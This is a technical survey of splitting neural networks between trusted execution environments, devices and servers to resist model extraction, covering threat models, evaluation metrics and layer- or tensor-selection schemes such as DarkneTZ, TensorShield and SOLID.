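# Splitting neural networks between secure hardware, device and cloud to resist extraction

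## Why models are split, and what the attacker can see

Model splitting is a family of techniques for running a neural network on a customer's device when the provider does not trust the customer. The provider keeps a small part of the network protected, either in a hardware-isolated area of the device or on its own server, and the device's ordinary processors run the rest. If the split works, the customer can use the model but cannot obtain a copy of it.

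Providers put models on customers' devices so that answers come back faster, the app works without a connection, and private photos and messages stay on the phone. But this also gives attackers a chance to steal the model. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI on mobile devices, describes how a model is stored and run there. An app includes the model as a file in a standard format, runtime software loads that file into memory, and the runtime passes the work to the main processor, a graphics processor (GPU) or a neural processing unit (NPU). An attacker can try to steal the model at any of these stages.

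Models are easiest to extract from storage. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which 41% of the apps that used machine learning left their models unprotected, and 66% of the protected models could still be extracted. Large vendors also leave weights exposed. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and fragments from Apple system images and devices and found learned parameters in plain form in 368 of them. That count may be a little high, since 43 of the 281 separate weight files they flagged passed the test on samples with no variation. The models are also small and single-purpose (text-message filters, battery prediction), so the result is better evidence of common practice than of how Apple would ship a model it badly wanted to protect.

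Encrypting a model's file does not protect its weights while the model runs. The processor needs them unencrypted to compute, so at some point they sit in memory, where someone who has compromised the operating system can read them, as Wang, Shi and colleagues point out in *TZ-LLM* (2025). An attacker can also capture the weights as they move between the host computer and its GPU over the PCIe bus, which is unencrypted. *Hermes Attack* (2020) describes an insider at a company that licenses a model and runs it on its own premises. To save the yearly fee, the insider attaches a logging device to the bus and reconstructs the model from the traffic.

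### Weights, activations and two kinds of arithmetic

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The *weights* are the numbers that training has fixed, and they are what the provider paid for. Anyone who copies the weights and the layout of the layers has copied the model. The *activations* are the lists that pass from layer to layer, and they change with every input.

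Most layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights, which is a *linear* operation. If the input is (2, 1) and the weight matrix has the columns (3, −1) and (0.5, −4), the first output is 2×3 + 1×(−1) = 5 and the second is 2×0.5 + 1×(−4) = −3. A *non-linear* operation follows. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so (5, −3) becomes (5, 0). ReLU has no weights, but it is necessary because two matrix products in a row amount to a single matrix product. Without non-linear operations between its layers, a deep network could do no more than a single layer.

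Matrix multiplication takes far more computation than the non-linear step that follows it. For a layer of width *n* that processes *l* words or word fragments at once, the matrix holds *n*² weights and the product takes about *n*²*l* multiplications, while the non-linear step performs only a few operations on each of the *nl* outputs. At a width of 768, typical of a small language model, the matrix holds 589,824 weights, and the product takes hundreds of times more computation than the non-linear step.

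Transformers, the architecture behind large language models (LLMs), use matrix products, normalisations and element-wise steps. Matrix products require by far the most computation, according to *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020), but some of them involve no weights. The attention mechanism multiplies activations by other activations to work out which words are relevant to which others. *Game of Arrows*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues, attributes about 66% of the computation to products with weights, about 25% to attention products, and under 8% to everything else. *Slalom*, by Tramèr and Boneh (2018), measured the non-linear share of computation at about 1.5% in VGG16, an older image classifier.

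The same matrices hold nearly all the secrets and account for most of the computation. The part of the model that the provider most wants to hide is therefore the hardest for a small protected processor to run. Most designs in this field try to work around this problem.

### What a trusted execution environment promises

The protected place on a customer's device is usually a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, gives the standard definition, under which outsiders cannot view or alter the data in use inside a TEE or alter the code that runs there. "Outsiders" includes the operating system, the administrator and anyone with physical access to the hardware. Many TEEs also support *attestation*, a signed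 statement of what code is running, which lets a provider check that it is sending weights or keys to a genuine TEE.

The *normal world* is everything outside the TEE, including the ordinary operating system, the main memory and usually the GPU. The term comes from Arm TrustZone, the TEE found on most phones. According to Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2021), TrustZone divides the system into a normal world and a trusted world. Software in the normal world cannot address the trusted world's memory, but trusted software can access the normal world's memory. Arm intended TrustZone for modest uses, such as managing cryptographic keys.

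Intel SGX works at a smaller scale. It sets aside a protected region, called an *enclave*, for a single application and treats even the operating system as hostile. Much of the research on splitting uses SGX, but Intel dropped it from its consumer Core processors with the 11th generation. ASUS's *Which Intel Platforms Can Be Used to Play Ultra HD Blue-Ray Discs?* explains that those discs relied on SGX for copy protection and will not play on newer machines. SGX measurements therefore serve more as an approximation of a client device than as a description of one a customer could buy today.

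Other TEEs isolate a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, from the host that runs it. Intel offers this as TDX, a feature of its Xeon processors aimed at cloud servers. These servers can hold a complete language model. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a 2025 evaluation by Chrapek and colleagues, who ran all of Llama 2 inside TDX, SGX and GPUs with their own protected mode. Phones and ordinary computers have nothing comparable, so the case for splitting is strongest there.

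### Why the whole model does not simply go inside

Early experiments showed that running a whole model inside the TEE, the obvious solution, was too slow to appeal to many people. The SGX processors that Tramèr and Boneh used reserved 128 MB of protected memory, but VGG16 takes about 500 MB, so the enclave had to keep swapping data in and out. The enclave also had no GPU, and adding processor threads didn't noticeably speed it up. An unprotected GPU ran networks at least 50 times faster.

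Later papers, including *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023), quote that figure as a slowdown of "up to 50×" for shielding a whole model. It compares a strong graphics card with one thread of a desktop processor, so it reflects the missing GPU at least as much as the overhead of isolation. *Slalom*'s enclave has the GPU compute the matrix products, checks the results and hides the user's input, but it leaves the weights readable. Researchers who wanted to protect the model itself kept this division of labour but had to find a way to hide the weights too.

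On phones, TrustZone can protect only a handful of memory regions, each physically contiguous, so manufacturers set aside a small amount of memory at start-up and leave the NPU in the normal world (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *FlexServe*). A language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 7.5 GB for its weights, even at 8 bits each. However, *FlexServe* and *TZ-LLM* both run complete language models inside TrustZone with the NPU's help, on development boards, so it is less clear than it was in 2018 that a client device must split its model.

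### The usual threat model

A threat model defines what the attacker can and cannot do. Papers on splitting mostly use the same one, which starts with the attacker owning the device.

The attacker can read everything in the normal world, including the *offloaded part* of the model, which runs there, and all data that crosses the *boundary* to the *shielded part* inside the TEE. The attacker can also learn more over time. Some defences change their secret keys every few rounds, and Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, assume that the attacker saves each new version of the disguised weights and compares them.

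*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) assumes the attacker also knows the full architecture and every detail of the protocol, and lacks only the keys inside the TEE. This follows the usual rule in cryptography that a system should stay safe when everything but the key is public.

Public models also help the attacker a great deal. Most companies fine-tune an open model on private data rather than train one from scratch. The attacker can work out which open model was used, download it, and compare this *public parent model* with whatever the device exposes. Zhang and colleagues based their critique of earlier defences on this point, because the designers of those defences had mostly considered how much the exposed layers would reveal to someone who had never seen a similar model.

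The attacker can also query the protected model, but the papers differ on how freely. Zhang and colleagues and several successors limit the attacker to a number of labelled answers that is less than 1% of the number of original training examples. *Amulet* (2025) allows any number of queries with any inputs. The looser assumption seems more natural for a personal device because, as *TinyMLOps* (2022) observes, a cloud provider might notice thousands of suspicious requests, but nobody is watching a model that runs locally. A cap on queries is realistic only if the shielded part of the model enforces it. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists authorisation of each request among the properties a defence should have.

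What a query returns also matters. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only a label ("cat") and no confidence score, and all 24 Android apps they checked behaved this way. This assumption is reasonable for a classifier but harder to apply to a language model, which normally outputs a long run of text.

Two further assumptions favour the defender. Many papers, including *Game of Arrows*, assume an "honest but curious" attacker, who records everything but runs the protocol as designed, though the paper on precomputed noise also lets the attacker tamper with messages. Nearly all of them also assume the TEE is secure, which is a strong assumption when the attacker is holding the device. They exclude physical attacks and *side channels*, which are indirect clues such as timing or power use.

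Anyone who can use a model can learn something by imitating its answers, even when the model never leaves the provider's server. Under these rules, the defender therefore aims only to stop the exposed part of the model from helping the attacker learn more than that.

### What the attacker wants

"Stealing a model" can mean several things, and a defence that stops one kind of theft may do little against another.

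The most literal form of extraction is recovering the *exact weights*, which *TinyMLOps* calls direct stealing. Where a scheme disguises its weights with secret keys, the attacker tries to find the keys, because anyone who has them can recover the original weights.

Often the attacker only needs a *substitute model*, which does the protected model's job about as well even if its weights differ. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the substitute's accuracy is at least the protected model's accuracy minus δ, the drop in accuracy the attacker will tolerate. The standard attack starts with the public parent model, copies in or reconstructs whatever the device exposes, and then briefly trains the result on answers collected from the protected model. A proof that nobody can recover the exact weights therefore doesn't rule out a successful attack, because a rough copy may reach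 the required accuracy after a little training.

An attacker may also want a starting point for a different task. Someone building a legal assistant might have no use for a rival's contract classifier itself, but could save much data and computing time by training onward from its weights. The right test is then how well the stolen material performs after fine-tuning on the attacker's own data. Accuracy on the protected model's original task can miss this threat completely, because partly recovered weights may give useless answers before fine-tuning and still be useful for further training.

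### What a provider can hide

One option is to hide layers. The provider trains the model as usual, then chooses which parts to put in the TEE. Zhang and colleagues found published schemes that shield the layers nearest the output, the layers nearest the input, randomly chosen middle layers, or the individual weights with the largest values. They object that in all of these schemes, the layers left outside the TEE can also carry private information, because fine-tuning may have spread it through the whole network.

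The provider can instead choose the split before training. It takes a public model as a *backbone*, leaves it unchanged, adds a small set of new weights and trains only those on the private data. These new weights are the *private part*, and they go into the TEE. The attacker can read the entire backbone, but it was already public. For language models, the private part is often an *adapter*, which contains everything that fine-tuning changed.

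The provider can instead hide *keys*. All the large matrices then stay in the normal world, in altered form. The device holds an altered matrix W̃ in place of the true W, computes XW̃ for the input X, and passes the result to the TEE, which uses the key to recover the correct product XW. A server can replace the TEE in any of these designs, with a network connection as the boundary.

Hiding keys looks like the best option because the secret is tiny and the GPU does all the heavy work, but undoing the disguise must take the TEE much less work than computing the original product. Zhou and colleagues give the simplest example of a disguise, or *mask*, that fails this test. It adds a matrix of random numbers R to W. The attacker learns very little, but the TEE must then subtract XR, which takes as much work to compute as XW. Practical schemes use changes that take less work to undo, such as reordering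 or rescaling the columns of the matrix, but these leave some of its original structure visible.

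## How protection is measured

To test a split, researchers give an attacker everything outside the TEE and see how good a substitute model the attacker can build. They compare the result with two baselines. In the *white-box baseline*, the attacker can read every weight. In the *black-box baseline*, the attacker has only the model's answers and public material, as if the whole model were inside the TEE. If the exposed part doesn't help the attacker, an attack on the split should do no better than the black-box baseline.

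### The standard test

Zhang and colleagues use the standard attack, in which the attacker copies the exposed weights into a public model, leaves the public weights in the layers hidden by the TEE, and then trains the model on the protected model's outputs. The black-box attacker trains the same way but starts from the unmodified public model, so any difference between the two results comes from the exposed weights. The white-box attacker already has the protected model and needs no training.

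The query budget is usually small, under 1% of the training set. CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, has 50,000 training images, so the attacker gets fewer than 500 labels, or about five per category.

Four measures of success are common:

- *Substitute accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the substitute classifies correctly. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of 47 papers on stealing image classifiers, point out that it means little unless the paper also gives the protected model's own accuracy.
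- *Fidelity* is the share of test inputs on which the substitute and the protected model agree, whether or not they are right. If the protected model mistakes a wolf for a dog, a substitute that makes the same mistake loses accuracy but gains fidelity.
- *Adversarial transfer* concerns inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. The attacker designs them on the substitute and counts how many also fool the protected model.
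- *Membership inference* means telling whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, so the attacker trains a second classifier to guess membership from the substitute's confidence. Half the test records are members, so random guessing scores 50%.

Transfer rates are hard to compare between papers because they depend on how much the attacker may alter each input. Zhang and colleagues allow a maximum change of 0.03, while Oliynyk and colleagues found limits ranging from 0.01 to 0.9 in twelve papers.

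### From accuracies to a score

One of the schemes Zhang and colleagues tested, DarkneTZ, keeps only the last layer in the TEE. The table gives their results for ResNet18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-100. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Measure | White-box | Last layer shielded | Black-box | Share of gap regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute accuracy | 81.63% | 70.11% | 15.41% | 83% |
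| Fidelity | 95.40% | 75.72% | 15.49% | 75% |
| Adversarial transfer | 100% | 99.68% | 25.98% | over 99% |
| Membership inference | 82.75% | 81.10% | 50.00% | 95% |

Papers often reduce such results to a single ratio, the substitute's accuracy divided by the black-box accuracy. Here it is 70.11 / 15.41, or 4.55. Another way to score the attack is to ask how much of the distance between the two baselines it covered:

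(70.11 − 15.41) / (81.63 − 15.41) = 54.70 / 66.22 ≈ 83%

In this table, hiding the last layer lowered the attacker's accuracy by about 11 points. It did almost nothing to stop adversarial transfer or membership inference, so it would help a provider worried about private training data less than one worried about a rival product.

The ratio is easy to misread when the black-box figure is high. Zhang and colleagues also applied the last-layer scheme to AlexNet, an older classifier, on a face dataset with only four categories. The black-box attacker reached 48.62%, the attacker on the split 88.74% and the white-box attacker 90.01%. The resulting ratio of 1.83 looks much safer than 4.55, but stealing the whole model would have raised it only to 1.85. The attacker on the split regained 97% of the gap between the black-box and white-box figures.

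The same ratio can also mean different things in different papers. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, where many tasks have two or three possible answers, the white-box baseline averages 1.46 times the black-box one, so a ratio of 1.45 means nearly complete theft. Averaging ratios also distorts the result, because the cases with the weakest black-box attackers get the most weight.

The share of the gap is a better guide, but it is unstable when the baselines are close together, because a point or two of random variation can then change it a lot. Reporting all three accuracies is safest.

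### The extraction game

Zhou and colleagues set up the test as a game that the attacker either wins or loses, as cryptographers do. The attacker gets up to *B* labelled examples and up to *T* versions of the disguised weights, one for each change of keys.

For each offloaded layer in each version, the attacker sees the input, the disguised weights and their product. As in the usual threat model, the attacker also knows the public parent model and the design of the scheme, but not the keys or anything else inside the TEE.

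The attacker may use any polynomial-time algorithm (roughly, one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows) and may choose later queries based on earlier answers. The attacker then submits a substitute model and wins if its accuracy is at most δ below the protected model's. Zhou and colleagues set δ at five percentage points for their classification tasks.

The two examples above look different under this rule. The protected ResNet18 has an accuracy of 79.94%, so an attacker needs 74.94% to win and loses with 70.11%, despite having regained 83% of the gap. The protected AlexNet has an accuracy of 89.42%, so the attacker needs 84.42% and wins with 88.74%. The game is useful because it tests whether the stolen copy is nearly as good as the original, but the first result should probably not reassure a provider much.

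The rule also does not account for what a black-box attacker could achieve anyway. On an easy task, a lightly fine-tuned public model might come within five points by itself, and the attacker would then win even if the whole model were inside the TEE. This did not happen in Zhou and colleagues' tests, where the black-box attacker always trailed the white-box one by about 18 points or more, but it could easily happen elsewhere. Results from the game therefore need to include the black-box figure.

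### How strong is a black-box attacker?

Matching the black-box baseline is a sensible target, but it doesn't make a model safe. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) concludes that query access alone is enough to approximate a model or partly reconstruct it. It describes earlier work in which Carlini and colleagues recovered some of the weights of production language models by querying them.

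An attack that does "no better than black-box" could produce a nearly useless copy or a rather good one, depending largely on the number of queries. With fewer than 500 labels, Zhang and colleagues' black-box attacker reached 19.88% accuracy against ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a ten-category dataset where guessing would give 10%. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports that an attack using artificially generated images reaches 84.22% on the same dataset with 10,000 queries. With 200,000 queries it reaches 87.8%, and adversarial transfer rises from 68.79% to 99.32%. The two attacks and their target models differ, so the number of queries doesn't explain the whole difference.

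The customary query budget, 1% of the size of the protected model's training set, is also low by the standards of the wider literature. Oliynyk and colleagues found that most experiments used up to 50,000 queries, or between 0.01 and 1 per training example, which puts 1% at the bottom of the range. Attackers without any real images need far more queries, often millions.

A fair test compares the split with the black-box baseline at several query budgets. Zhang and colleagues tested their own defence this way, with 50 to 30,000 queries, and found no statistically significant difference from the baseline.

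The amount of information in each answer also matters. A label from 100 categories carries at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so 500 labels carry at most about 415 bytes, the size of a short paragraph of plain text. A language model can return more than that in one reply. This comparison is rough because text is repetitive, but it agrees with research on classifiers. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that confidence scores make extraction easier than bare labels do, although an attacker with enough queries can extract a model from labels alone.

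The baseline is also harder to establish when a model generates text. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the text answers of a 70-billion-parameter one. With 1,000 queries, a method called Model Leeching averaged 61.05% on six benchmarks, close to the best result. But its answers were the least similar to the large model's, with a similarity score of 0.073. Another method, QEDKS, scored 0.349 for similarity and averaged 59.10% on the benchmarks. The small model was already capable before the attack, so the benchmark results do not show how much it learned from the large one.

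Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell for both of those methods when they raised the budget to 10,000 queries. A black-box baseline for a language model should therefore be the best result from several attacks and budgets. If researchers run only one weak attack, they will underestimate what the attacker can do without the exposed weights and may blame the split for losses that would have happened anyway.

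Most of the evidence comes from much simpler models. Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 45 used CIFAR-10 or one of two sets of tiny greyscale images of handwritten digits or clothing. One attack they reviewed worked on the digits but failed on CIFAR-10, so even a modest change of task can alter the result. Zhou and colleagues tested language models with up to 1.54 billion parameters, but only on classification tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. It isn't obvious what "within five points" should mean for a model that writes essays or code.

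### Whether the attack fits the defence

A low attack score can mean that the defence is strong or that the researchers used the wrong attack. Each method of disguising a model leaves different traces, and an attack designed to detect one kind may miss another. Oliynyk and colleagues note that testing a defence against attacks adapted to it is already standard practice in research on adversarial examples, and they call for similar guidelines on model stealing.

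*Game of Arrows* broke earlier schemes, then proposed ArrowCloak, a way of disguising weights that resisted the attack used against them. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) later broke ArrowCloak with an attack aimed at the structure of its mask, and Zhou and colleagues also broke it.

Zhou and colleagues' own replacement has not yet undergone such a test. They ran their existing attack on it without adapting it. The substitute model's accuracy averaged 1.00 times the black-box figure, but they say this is no guarantee.

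Even that average slightly overstates the protection, because ratios below 1, which went as low as 0.78, pull it down. A ratio below 1 only means that the disguised weights were a worse starting point than the public model, and a sensible attacker would start from the public model instead. Counting every ratio below 1 as 1 raises the average to about 1.06. The difference is small, and much of it may be noise, but an average can hide a leak in a particular model. In one case the substitute reached 66.94% against a black-box figure of 51.17%, a ratio of 1.31.

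There may also be too few people trying to break these defences. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on AI that runs on devices and found that about half of the defence papers dealt with model theft, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers.

### Experiments and proofs

An experiment gives a lower bound on how much an attacker can extract from a split network, since a better attack may extract more. A cryptographic proof sets an upper bound that holds for every attacker who fits its stated assumptions, including those using methods not yet invented.

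The *one-time pad*, which Zhang and colleagues use to hide activations from the GPU, is a simple example. The TEE adds a secret random number to each value and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. If the prime is 11, the value is 3 and the random number is 9, the sum is 12 and the GPU receives the remainder, 1. Any value from 0 to 10 could have produced that 1, each with exactly one random number. If all the random numbers are equally likely, the GPU's owner learns nothing about the value, however much computing power they have. The proof fails if the TEE reuses a random number or leaks it.

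The ideal proof for a whole split would show that an attacker could use only the model's answers and public material to produce a convincing imitation of everything visible outside the TEE. Cryptographers call this a *simulation* argument. It would mean that the exposed part does not help an attacker do more than a black-box attack allows, though black-box attacks would still be possible.

Zhou and colleagues use simulation more narrowly, to prove that a combination of two disguises is no easier to attack than either one alone. The proof holds if an attacker could convert what they see under one disguise into what they would see under both. It ranks schemes but doesn't show that any of them is secure.

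The full-size random mask described earlier would come much closer to the ideal, but removing it takes too much of the TEE's computing resources. Designers of less demanding disguises have so far had to rely mainly on experiments to measure protection.

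## Choosing which layers or weights to hide

A provider who hides only some layers in secure hardware leaves the rest of the model's trained weights readable and unmodified. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* counts this among the early strategies for protecting a model on someone else's hardware. The strategy's security depends entirely on which weights are hidden.

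Zhang and colleagues write the choice as an optimisation problem. A configuration *C* specifies what goes into the TEE, for example "the last three layers". Its cost is the share of the model's multiplications and additions that the TEE must perform. Its risk is how well an attack does against it, measured for example by the substitute model's accuracy. The best configuration, *C*\*, is the cheapest one whose risk stays within a tolerance Δ of the black-box baseline:

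*C*\* = the *C* with the lowest cost(*C*), subject to |risk(*C*) − risk(black-box)| < Δ

Hiding the whole model always meets the condition, at a cost of 100%. Splitting is worthwhile only if something much cheaper meets it too.

A layer's share of a model's computation can differ a lot from its share of the weights. Most layers in an image classifier are *convolutions*, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in a grid. A convolution with a 32-by-32 output grid performs 2 × 32 × 32 = 2,048 operations per weight, while one with a 4-by-4 grid performs only 32. Grids usually shrink and layers gain weights towards the output, so the last few layers can hold most of a model's weights while doing a much smaller share of its computation.

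Testing every possible set of layers to hide is impractical. ResNet18 has 18 main layers with weights, which allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sets, and testing each one requires training a substitute model. Researchers began with simple rules instead.

### Four early rules

*DarkneTZ*, published in 2020, runs the more sensitive layers, those nearest the output, inside the TEE and the rest outside it. It was designed for phones and small connected devices whose TEEs had little memory, and mainly to protect against membership inference. The last layers are a natural choice to hide because they turn the features the network has detected into a decision. They are also the layers a company is most likely to have trained from scratch, since a public model usually sorts pictures into different categories from the ones the company needs.

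Serdab, also from 2020, hides the layers nearest the input. Zhang and colleagues tested it with the first four layers in the TEE. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Serdab's purpose as protecting general information, whereas DarkneTZ protects the classifier. Early layers in an image model detect features such as edges and textures, and every later layer depends on them. Hiding these layers is less useful to the defender because public models already handle edges and textures well.

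A scheme that Zhang and colleagues call Magnitude selects individual weights. It puts the 1% with the largest absolute values into the TEE, along with the ReLU steps, and leaves the other 99% outside. Large weights tend to affect the output more. In the earlier example, the input (2, 1) and the weights (0.5, −4) gave −3, which ReLU turned into 0. Without the −4, the final output is 1. Without the 0.5, the sum is −4, which ReLU still turns into 0. However, a large weight may have been just as large in the public parent model. If the public weight was −3.9, an attacker can use it in place of the hidden −4 with almost no effect on the output.

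*SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) spreads the hidden part through the network. At its recommended setting, the TEE holds a random 20% of the layers, taken from the middle of the model, and the scheme rescales the weights left outside. In tests on six models, it ran about as fast as earlier partition schemes, and the paper reports stronger protection. It puts a heavier load on the TEE than the other three rules do at the settings Zhang and colleagues tested.

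Zhang and colleagues note that the DarkneTZ and Magnitude papers showed their defences working, but only against attackers who did not start from a public model. An attacker who used the public parent model to fill in the hidden layers or weights came close to the white-box baseline against all four selection rules in many cases.

### How much the rules would have to hide

A provider could respond by hiding more under the same rule. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers and four datasets, for twelve cases per rule. They moved the cut between layers step by step, or raised the hidden share of weights or layers through eight settings from 0 to 100%, until the attack did no better than the black-box baseline. The table gives the share of computation that ended up in the TEE.

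| What the TEE hides | Average share needed to stop model stealing | Cases (of 12) that needed the whole model | Average share needed to stop membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layers | 82.13% | 8 | 16.51% |
| First layers | 94.88% | 11 | 68.46% |
| Largest weights | 90.60% | 6 | 56.05% |
| Random middle layers | 95.42% | 10 | 42.28% |

In 35 of the 48 cases, nothing short of the whole model stopped model stealing.

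DarkneTZ does better in the last column, where hiding deep layers protected the training data with an average overhead of 16.51%, and never more than 23.97%. The rule therefore suits the threat its designers had in mind. Protection still requires hiding more than the final layer, which on its own did almost nothing against membership inference in the ResNet18 example above.

The required share also varies in ways that are hard to predict. With AlexNet's deep layers shielded, 100% of the computation had to run inside the secure hardware for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only 39.44% for STL10 (another set of photographs) and UTKFace (the four-category face dataset). With ResNet18, STL10 also needed 100%, while UTKFace needed 37.46%.

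UTKFace might be easier because its high black-box baseline leaves the defence less to achieve, but that can't explain STL10, where AlexNet's black-box attacker reached only 15.26%, compared with 24.38% on CIFAR-10. The test itself may cause some of the irregularity. If attack accuracy levels off just above the baseline, a difference of a point or two can decide whether the result is 39% or 100%. A looser tolerance would probably lower many of the figures. A provider using one of these rules would still have to run the attack on its own model and data to find out where to cut.

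### Measuring which weights matter

TensorShield automates that search. It works on *tensors*, meaning single arrays of weights such as one convolution's filters, and gives each a score for how much its exposure would help a thief. For tensor *k* the score is

*I*ₖ = [(1/*n*) Σ (∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ) Δ*w*ᵢ] × [1 − cos(*f*(private model), *f*(public model))]

The first bracket measures how much the tensor contributed to training. *L* is the loss, which training tries to reduce. The derivative ∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with weight *i*, and Δ*w*ᵢ is the latest change in that weight, so their product estimates how much that change affected the loss. Dividing by *n*, the number of weights in the tensor, keeps large tensors from scoring highly just because of their size.

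The second bracket compares the private model with its public parent. The function *f* is Grad-CAM, an existing technique that produces a heat map showing which parts of an image influence its classification. The cosine is 1 when the two heat maps have the same pattern, which makes the score zero. The attacker could get such a tensor from the public model, so there is little point in hiding it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one tensor has a training contribution of 5 and a cosine of 0.9, and another has a contribution of 1 and a cosine of 0.2. Multiplying each contribution by one minus the cosine gives scores of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the second tensor is protected first. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, Sun and colleagues found that the first convolution had much the same heat map as its public counterpart, while one in the third group of layers differed sharply.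 This gives some support to the suspicion that Serdab's rule protects material the attacker already has.

The scores rank the tensors but don't determine how many to protect, so TensorShield hides the top *k*, simulates the standard attack on the rest and aims for an attack accuracy no more than one percentage point above the fully shielded case. A full simulation takes about 100 passes through the attacker's training data, but the early passes are enough to predict the result, because a substitute model that starts with useful weights begins with a lower loss. Comparing the starting loss and its rate of decline with the fully shielded case took 10.9 passes on average, 89.1% fewer than a full simulation. Once a set of tensors meets the target, the system reduces the protected share of each as far as the target allows.

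For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, TensorShield protected about 8% of the weights and limited the attack to roughly the accuracy it reaches when the whole model is shielded (the black-box baseline). Hiding the last four layers instead covered more than 85% of the weights but did not achieve this. Across all the models and datasets, the attacker's accuracy against TensorShield averaged 1.03 times the black-box baseline for model stealing and 1.00 times for membership inference.

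TensorShield times each operation on the device, then either computes each protected tensor in the TEE or sends it to the GPU in disguised form, whichever is quicker. On a HiKey960 board, which is built around a phone processor, the reported speed-up over GroupCover, a scheme that disguises every linear layer, averaged 5.85 times and reached 25.35. Over Occlumency, which runs the whole model in the TEE, it averaged 4.32 times and reached 16.89. ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 took 0.124 seconds with TensorShield, 0.299 with the whole model in the TEE and 0.926 with GroupCover, so in this case GroupCover was three times slower than running everything in the TEE. On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, where the GPU could not help, TensorShield's average speed-up over GroupCover fell to 1.74 times.

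The preparation is fairly quick. Timing the operations took 23 minutes on the HiKey960. For the Raspberry Pi, Sun and colleagues report a total of 1 hour 25 minutes, though the steps they list add up to 2 hours 23 minutes. A provider does the timing once for each type of device, but has to repeat the scoring and simulated attacks for each new model.

A bigger problem is that TensorShield chooses which tensors to hide using a simulated attack, then measures its security with essentially the same attack, a standard method called Knockoff Nets, so good results are to be expected. In the ResNet18 example, about 92% of the weights stay readable, and private training may have changed all of them. An attacker with more queries or a different training method might exploit them in ways the simulation missed. The experiments also cover only image classifiers. Sun and colleagues leave language models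 to future work, which would need a replacement for the score based on image heat maps.

### The early layers of a language model

In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask the same question about language models with up to 70 billion parameters. The customer might be a hospital that is not allowed to send patient data to an outside service but wants to run and fine-tune a vendor's closed model on its own machines. The "middle path" keeps a few layers in secure hardware and gives the customer the rest. Each extra hidden layer leaves the customer less to adapt, so the researchers look for the smallest hidden set that protects the model about as well as hiding all of it.

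A language model of this kind is a stack of near-identical *decoder layers*, 80 of them in Llama2-70B. Huang and colleagues argue that the hidden layers should be near the bottom, where the text enters. An attacker can only approximate a missing layer, and if that layer is early, the errors pass through all the layers above. They prove a version of this for a simplified transformer of infinite depth with one layer hidden. If the hidden layer is below some critical depth, an attacker's randomly trained replacement almost surely makes the output collapse to *rank one*, where the rows of numbers for the different words are all multiples of a single row and the words become hard to distinguish. Above that depth, the collapse is no longer guaranteed. The proof leaves out the feed-forward half of each real decoder layer and doesn't give the critical depth for any particular model, so the argument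 depends mostly on the experiments.

In those experiments, the attacker knows the architecture and all the exposed weights, replaces the hidden layers with randomly initialised ones, and trains the resulting copy on 51,000 examples of general questions and instructions. Huang and colleagues divide the copy's score by the original's and average this ratio over the benchmarks. Their system, SOLID, picks how many bottom layers to hide.

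| Model | Share of model hidden by SOLID | Copy's score with SOLID | Copy's score with only the last layer hidden | Copy's score with everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 2.5% | 21.9% | 77.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | about 3% | 25.3% | 86.5% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | about 3% | 22.5% | 73.7% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 6.25% | 23.9% | 88.9% | 22.4% |

Even the worst copies score above 20% because some of the tests are multiple choice, so guessing earns some points. On TriviaQA, where the model must write its own answer, the copy of Llama2-70B scored almost nothing when two bottom layers were hidden and 72.3% of the original's score when only the last layer was hidden. Increasing the attacker's data to 500,000 examples barely raised the Llama2-7B copy's score under SOLID (from 25.3% to 25.8%), but raised it from 86.5% to 96.9% when only the last layer was hidden.

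The best layers to hide depend on the model. In Llama2-7B, hiding a single layer worked well anywhere up to about the fourteenth of 32. In Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, only hiding the first pair of layers gave good protection. In the much smaller OPT-350M, the middle layers were the best to hide. Hiding more layers can also make fine-tuning less effective for the customer. When Huang and colleagues increased the number of hidden layers in Llama2-7B from one to five, its accuracy after fine-tuning for mathematics fell from 29% to 21%.

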